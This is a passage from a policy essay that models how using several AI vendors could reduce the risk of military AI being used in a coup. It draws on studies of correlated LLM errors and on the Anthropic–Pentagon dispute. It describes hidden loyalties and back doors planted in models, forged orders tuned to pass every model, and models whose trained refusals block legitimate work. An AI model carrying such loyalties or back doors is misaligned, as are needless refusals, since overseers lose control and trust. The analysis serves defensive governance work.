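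The beta-factor model is the most common way to calculate the effect. In it, a fraction β of each unit's chance of failure, p, comes from causes that hit every unit, and the rest comes from causes that hit one unit alone. If p is 0.1 for each vendor and β is also 0.1, a common cause compromises every vendor with probability 0.01, and each vendor has a further 0.09 chance of being compromised separately.

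If there are two vendors and a plotter needs both, the probability of getting both through separate causes is 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081. Including the common cause, the risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0081, or about 0.018. The table gives the same calculation for larger numbers of vendors.

| Vendors | Compromised vendors the plotter needs | Risk if vendors are independent | Risk if β is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
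| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Very many | More than half | Close to 0 | Close to 0.010 |

If vendors can fail from a common cause, the risk never falls below βp (0.01 here), however many vendors the state adds. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, says that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. He finds that when common causes matter and failures are fairly rare, adding identical units beyond the first two or three usually does little for reliability.

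Common causes of failure lower the risk of a seizure if one vendor's force is enough to carry it out. The risk is then 0.27 with three independent vendors, but if the three always failed together it would be 0.1, the same as with one vendor.

The model is crude because it assumes that a cause hits either one unit or all of them. An engineer who worked first for A and then for B might compromise exactly two vendors. If a plotter needs only two of the three vendors, that is as bad as compromising all three, but with five vendors it would leave the plotter one short. Extra vendors therefore help against causes that reach a few companies, but hardly at all against causes that reach most of them.

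Engineers often estimate β with a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, has about 40 questions on topics such as physical separation and staff training. Rausand reports that it gives values of 0.5 to 5 per cent for the computers that make decisions and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and the devices that act on the decisions. These values are for accidental failures. β is probably higher for vendors under attack, because a plotter would search for shared weaknesses, one of which can be more useful than several separate ones.

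### Twenty-seven programs for one missile launcher

Using different companies should lower β if people who work apart make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this on software. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on one million randomly generated cases and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

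Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the first shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

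Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of writing software in several versions, and three of his former students criticised the experiment. They said that its student programmers had worked without proper development rules and that the programs were tested too little. They also cited their own six-version study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before the final tests was identical.

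Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the Los Angeles experiments with published failure rates. The six-version study had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed in the same cases, though different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A later NASA-led experiment with 20 versions, whose team included one of the critics, also found that the failures were not independent. The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence.

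Their figures show that separate versions still helped, and they never claimed otherwise. On average, a single version failed in about 700 of the million cases, and a majority vote of three failed in about 40. Three independent versions with the same failure rates would have failed in about one. Voting removed about 94 per cent of the failures, but left roughly 40 times as many as independent versions would have. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton that also supports the conclusion that several versions can be worth having even when they are not independent.

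### Mistakes that language models share

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether programs written by different AI models fail independently, using twelve models and 224 programming problems. A vote among three programs from different models achieved 43 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and a vote among five achieved only 44 per cent. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was below 30 per cent.

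Models also often make the same mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. Across 349 models on a second set of questions, most of which had more options, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had different developers and designs.

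Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, in a study of 130 models. They compared models only with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. This makes it harder for an army to get models that are both the strongest available and independent.

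Newer models also tend to err together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always erred together.

For n judges with an average error correlation ρ, Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges would provide the same amount of evidence:

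n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For these three models, this number is 3/2.12, or about 1.4. It differs from the effective number of forces, which depends only on the forces' sizes. The majority of the three models was wrong 6.7 per cent of the time. If three independent judges were each wrong 8 per cent of the time, their majority would be wrong only 1.8 per cent of the time. On a second set of questions, about safety, the majority was slightly less accurate than the average single model.

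A panel that approves military orders would have to judge law and evidence, and the studies closest to those tasks are discouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98 per cent of them, but a majority vote has no way to identify which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the other results suggest that stronger models would be more alike.

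Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, comes closest to measuring how often models from different vendors all fail together. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent), so no vote among them could have got those problems right. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of only about 2 per cent, so a ministry that compared its vendors two at a time would underestimate the risk that they all fail at once.

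Chen's smaller group of 15 models allows a rough estimate of β. On a mixed set of questions, the best model got 7.7 per cent wrong and all 15 models got the same 3.3 per cent wrong, so about two fifths of the best model's mistakes were common to all. On a harder set the share was one fifth. The estimates rest on only 16 and 6 questions, respectively, that every model got wrong, but both are well above the tenth that Jones reports for engineered systems.

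### What the shared mistakes do not measure

All these experiments measure answers to questions, many of them multiple-choice. Some of the shared "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make the best models look more alike than they are.

The average figures in these results may even be too optimistic for judging joint approval, because test questions aren't written to deceive and a plotter's order would be. A plotter could write hundreds of versions of an emergency decree, try each on the public models of all three companies, and send one that every model accepts, however rare such versions are. A ministry can make this harder by keeping its military models secret and training them differently from the public ones, though a plotter who works for a vendor may have a copy.

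The experiments give very little evidence about whether vendors would be disloyal or broken into together. Models from A and B could give identical answers to every mathematics problem even if only A's served a plotter. Two models that never made the same mistake could still run in the same data centre, where one corrupt technician might tamper with both. No comparable measurement of β seems to exist for compromised vendors, so a ministry has to look at what its vendors have in common.

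### How one event could reach several vendors

Rausand describes the search for coupling factors as a search for similarities, such as shared design, software, staff or location. At least seven similarities between AI vendors are worth checking for.

- **Training data:** Companies train their models on overlapping collections of text from the internet, as prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, points out. Someone who planted documents there might influence several models at once.
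- **Other models' outputs:** Companies sometimes train a model on text that another company's model wrote. A hidden loyalty in A's model might then pass into B's.
- **Common software:** Competing companies use many of the same operating systems and free software libraries. A hacker who finds a flaw in one of these can try it on every vendor.
- **Staff:** Researchers and engineers move between companies. One disloyal engineer could leave a back door at A and another at B.
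- **Chips and cloud computing:** Nearly all frontier models depend on Nvidia's chips, and several vendors may rent the same data centres. A flaw in the chips' built-in software could expose or disable all of them.
- **The integrator:** A company such as Palantir may connect every vendor's model to the army's data and weapons. Whoever controlled that platform could show all the models false evidence or change their answers on the way back.
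- **The government:** A state has legal power over every company on its territory. One secret order could make all of them change their models in the same way.

The integrator is probably the most urgent of these to fix, because whoever controls the platform could defeat a vote even if every vendor were honest. It's also among the easier ones, since the ministry can hire different firms to connect different vendors and have each model sign its answers.

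Chips are harder to keep independent. prue suggests reviving a US defence policy of the 1960s to 1980s that required at least two separate plants to be able to make each critical electronic part. That protects an army if one plant closes, but two plants that make the same design will reproduce any flaw in it. To protect against a plotter, the vendors would need chips of different designs, such as AMD's for one and Google's for another. A company that has built its software around Nvidia's chips might need years to switch.

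### What three or four vendors are worth

Of the eight companies with agreements for US classified networks, only three or four would count as AI vendors if the rest supplied only chips, cloud computing or the software around the models.

The next table applies the beta-factor model to three vendors, where the plotter needs two, and to four, where the plotter needs three. Each vendor again has a 0.1 chance of being compromised. The last row uses the higher of the two shares from Chen's tests. Those tests measured mistakes, so the figure is only a guess at how often vendors would be compromised together.

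| Share of compromises common to all vendors (β) | Risk with three vendors | Risk with four vendors | Reduction from adding the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.004 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 61% |
| 0.4 | 0.050 | 0.041 | 18% |

In the worst row, buying from three vendors instead of one still halves the risk, from 0.10 to 0.05. Adding a fourth would nearly eliminate the risk if all the vendors were independent, but here it removes less than a fifth of what remains, and even a hundred vendors would leave the risk at 0.04 or higher.

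The ministry would do better to reduce what the vendors share than to add a fourth vendor. In the worst row, each vendor has a 0.04 chance of being compromised by a common cause and a 0.06 chance of being compromised separately. If moving the vendors to different platforms and data centres cut the common risk by three quarters, to 0.01, and left the separate risk unchanged, the risk with three vendors would fall from 0.050 to about 0.020. That is less than half the risk with four vendors that share everything.

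This calculation changes the common risk directly rather than lowering β. Rausand points out that the model holds each unit's total chance of failure constant, so lowering β makes separate failures appear more frequent. A ministry that represented its improvements by lowering β would therefore undervalue them.

For joint approval, the ministry should choose models by how differently they err, which it can't tell from their makers' names. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using an auditor from another model family did not reduce shared errors. The second model helped most when one model was reluctant to give a verdict and the other was decisive. The study tried only six arrangements, so its results only hint at what to test. Chen found slightly less correlation between models from different companies than between models from the same company (0.46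 against 0.53 on his mixed set), so different companies are still worth using.

Adding weaker models is a poor way to get independence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six frontier ones, its evidence went from being worth 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A human officer may be a better addition, since people probably make different mistakes from the models, though an officer is slower and easier to threaten.

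The ministry can also measure the floor for its own panel. Its lawyers could write several hundred forged decrees and false intelligence reports, mix them with genuine ones, and count the forgeries that every model accepts. They would need to repeat the test with new forgeries after every model update, because updates that make the models more accurate may also make them more alike.

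## When the government that buys the AI is the threat

Testing models with forged decrees prepares a ministry for a plotter who has to forge them, but not for a head of state, who can sign real ones. He also appoints the officials who choose the vendors, so if one vendor refuses an illegal order, he can give it to another, which a disloyal company can't do.

Suppose a president orders armed drones to close the parliament, and each vendor independently refuses with probability 0.8. If he can go from vendor to vendor until one complies, he fails only if they all refuse, so with n vendors he succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That is 0.20 with one vendor, 0.36 with two, 0.49 with three and 0.83 with eight.

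Adding vendors reduces the risk from compromised ones. With a 0.1 chance of compromise each, that risk falls from 0.10 with one vendor to 0.028 with three. But if x is the chance that the president gives such an order, the two extra vendors also add 0.288x of risk from the president. Three vendors are therefore worse than one overall if x is above 0.25. In a country whose presidents often try to stay in office past their terms, x could easily be that high.

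All this assumes that a government can easily replace a vendor that refuses. A vendor recently refused the United States government, although it was refusing a contract term rather than an illegal order.

### The Pentagon's vendors, 2025 to 2026

*Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. But on classified networks, the Pentagon relied on one model, Anthropic's Claude.

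The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, came into conflict with Anthropic. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

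Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said the department had "many other vendors to choose from", who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Congress created the supply-chain risk category for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems.

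Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave departments that depended on them six months to do so. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater".

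By May the department had agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks. On 31 August ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, a portal the department built for unclassified work by its more than 3 million military and civilian staff (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. He also said that the work on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, had moved months earlier (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

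Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, doubt that the military has found an adequate replacement, but the reports of difficulty they cite date from March. They also note that in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google withdrew from Project Maven, the programme that produced the targeting platform. Palantir quickly took over the contract. Neither company's withdrawal stopped the work it objected to.

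Replacing Claude still took more than six months, far longer than a coup lasts. But the switch was slow partly because Claude had been the only model on the classified networks. If the army has already cleared several vendors' models and connected them to the same platform, switching between them might take minutes.

A vendor with a clear technical lead is harder to drop and would have more bargaining power than one that is only as good as its rivals. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" on a new contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence.

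Officials gave ordinary reasons for wanting several vendors. Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of any dispute, because the leading company changes from month to month and the Pentagon's model might have fallen behind. Another official told Vincent that the aim was to prevent vendor lock. No official mentions preventing a coup in the statements that Albon and Vincent report.

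To avoid vendor lock-in, the department's engineers therefore make the models as interchangeable as possible, so that it can drop one and keep using the rest. A president would want the same ability if one vendor refused an order.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and broken the rules for designation.

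Michael had written in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its loss of trust in the company. Lin stressed that the department is free to choose its vendors, but she objected to the wider punishment and also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

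A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it would not do work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He was also concerned that over-restricted models could shut down unexpectedly and make operations fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

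Katsas's fear is more plausible for future models than for installed ones, since Anthropic trains each new version, but it applies to every vendor. Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" when the court heard the case in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If she is right, the department would have the same worry about any company whose model replaced Claude.

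The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, 2026). The company argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

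The timing of the rulings matters more here than which judge was right. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial control over how the department obtains AI during an active conflict, and sided with the department. By the time they ruled on the designation itself, the department had moved most of the work. A vendor that refused an illegal order could likewise win in court long after the order had done its damage. Judges are also likely to defer most to the government in a war or an emergency, which is when a president who wants to stay in power illegally has the best excuse to act.

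### When one refusal is enough

The effect of a refusal depends on what the president can do with the vendors that comply. The table keeps the assumption that each vendor refuses an illegal order with probability 0.8.

| Equal vendors | President can give every unit to any vendor that complies | Each vendor keeps its own units, and he needs more than half | Every vendor must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
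| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.0003 |

If the president cannot move units from one vendor to another, extra vendors protect the parliament from him as well as from a disloyal company. With three vendors, losing that power cuts his chance of success from 0.49 to 0.10, half his chance with a single vendor. The conflict between protecting against him and protecting against a disloyal company comes mostly from his power to move units.

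The 0.10 assumes that the fleets that refuse also defend the parliament. If they only refuse, the figure may go back to 0.49. The president would normally order them to deploy, so the law must let others give that order, including some he cannot dismiss, such as the leaders of the legislature. With two vendors, the probability that exactly one complies is 0.32, which would leave a standoff that suits the incumbent.

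Requiring every vendor to approve makes an unlawful order least likely to go through, though it also blocks more lawful orders, as the calculation for two keys showed. The requirement helps only if the president can't change which vendors are on the panel. Suppose three vendors must approve, but he can replace any that refuses with another from a pool of eight. He then needs only three of the eight to comply, which happens with probability 0.20, so the panel gives no more protection than a single vendor.

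The vendors may not decide independently either. Suppose the government would punish the first of three vendors for refusing, and this would make the other two only 50 per cent likely to refuse. The president's chance of success would then be 80 per cent instead of 49 per cent. If a refusal by the first would instead encourage the others, making them 95 per cent likely to refuse, his chance would be 28 per cent. The Anthropic dispute offers some evidence for each possibility. OpenAI made its deal within hours, but employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

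### Rules that would have to come with the number

To stop a president from trying one vendor after another until one complies, every vendor's models would have to refuse the same orders. If a common rule raised each vendor's chance of refusing from 0.8 to 0.95, a president free to try all three would succeed with probability 0.14, compared with 0.2 for a single vendor without the rule. The vendors should be independent in everything except a short shared list of forbidden orders, which might include sending armed machines against the legislature, the courts or the officials who count votes.

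A contract clause would not be enough. Anthropic's limits on Claude were purely contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used the model. Developers would have to train the refusal into the models, or engineers would have to build it into the locks on the weapons.

Trained refusals also get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which turned down some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners found a solution. That is a good reason to keep the list of refusals short and to test the models before the army accepts them, as the War Department already does. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, so inspectors who test its refusals know what the army has installed, unless somebody later retrains or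 replaces it. If the inspectors worked for the legislature, the president could not simply order them to approve a more obedient version.

A common rule has weaknesses of its own. A loophole in its wording would affect every vendor's model at once, and whoever writes the rule could make all the vendors comply with an order as easily as refuse it. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause was also a common rule, and a president could invoke it by calling his martial-law decree lawful. The list of forbidden orders should therefore be in a statute that the executive can't amend alone.

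The state would also have to limit how fast a government can replace a vendor. Under the American law in the San Francisco case, the defence secretary must already consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress before excluding a supplier. Hegseth announced the designation on social media before the department had completed these steps, and the government later conceded procedural errors. A president in the middle of a coup would be even less likely to follow such procedures.

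But a state must be able to act quickly against a vendor that really is compromised. It could let the ministry disarm a vendor's machines at once but make it wait, perhaps 60 days, before giving them to another vendor, unless the legislature agrees to a shorter wait. A president could still abuse the power to disarm by grounding two loyal fleets and leaving the obedient one in sole command of the capital. A rule that grounding a second fleet there automatically grounds the third could prevent this. As with hourly permissions to fly, units at the border would probably need looser rules.

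The legislature or the courts should also hold a key. If the machines could not act on a listed order without approval from an officer of the legislature, and that officer refused an illegal order with probability 0.8, the president's chance with three replaceable vendors would fall from 0.49 to 0.10. The key has to be physical or cryptographic, because suing afterwards is too slow. In a country where the president's party controls the legislature, the law could give a second key to the opposition.

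An independent party must also be able to check that these locks work. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns the Maven platform, though taxpayers paid to develop it, and that the military largely rents its AI and so has limited ability to oversee it. They want the government to rebuild its own expertise, especially in the data the models learn from. Greater public ownership would reduce a company's power to misuse the platform but could increase the president's, unless inspectors from outside the executive branch also had access.

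### Whether companies should have a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Michael said that the military's rules should not be "in the hands of one private company". The objection has merit because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A company might refuse an order because of its politics, its investors or its business in another country, and say it was acting on conscience. If it refused in the middle of a battle, soldiers could die. The state wanted several vendors so that no single company would have power over the armed forces, and a company that can stop a lawful operation has some of that power.

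The objection is harder to apply to what Anthropic did. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond those limits. Amodei wrote publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor.

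A company that refuses a sale has no veto if the buyer can go elsewhere. That is a good defence of Anthropic, but it weakens the case for relying on vendors to stop a president. If the government can easily replace a company, the company's refusal does little to threaten or protect democracy. If it can't, the refusal could stop a coup, but it could also stop a lawful operation.

The better reply is to take the choice away from the companies. If the legislature writes the list of forbidden orders, elected representatives hold the veto, and the vendors only build it into their models. A model may still misjudge a real emergency, but the list would cover only armed machines in a few places, and a government facing gunmen inside the parliament could send police officers.

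This reply does not settle the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Reasonable people disagree about how far the military should use AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a short list aimed at coups would not cover most of those uses. Congress could decide these questions, but until it does, the choice is between the executive's reading of "lawful" and a company's ethical judgment, and neither is a good permanent arrangement.

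Companies' refusals could still give useful warning. The law could require the system to automatically notify the leaders of the legislature, the courts and the commanders of the other fleets whenever a model refuses a listed order. If the president asks the vendors one at a time, there is a 0.8 probability that the first refuses, which sets off the alarm before he finds a vendor that will comply. This fails if he knows which one to ask, and he may well have learned this during contract negotiations. The system should therefore send every listed order to all the vendors' models at once.
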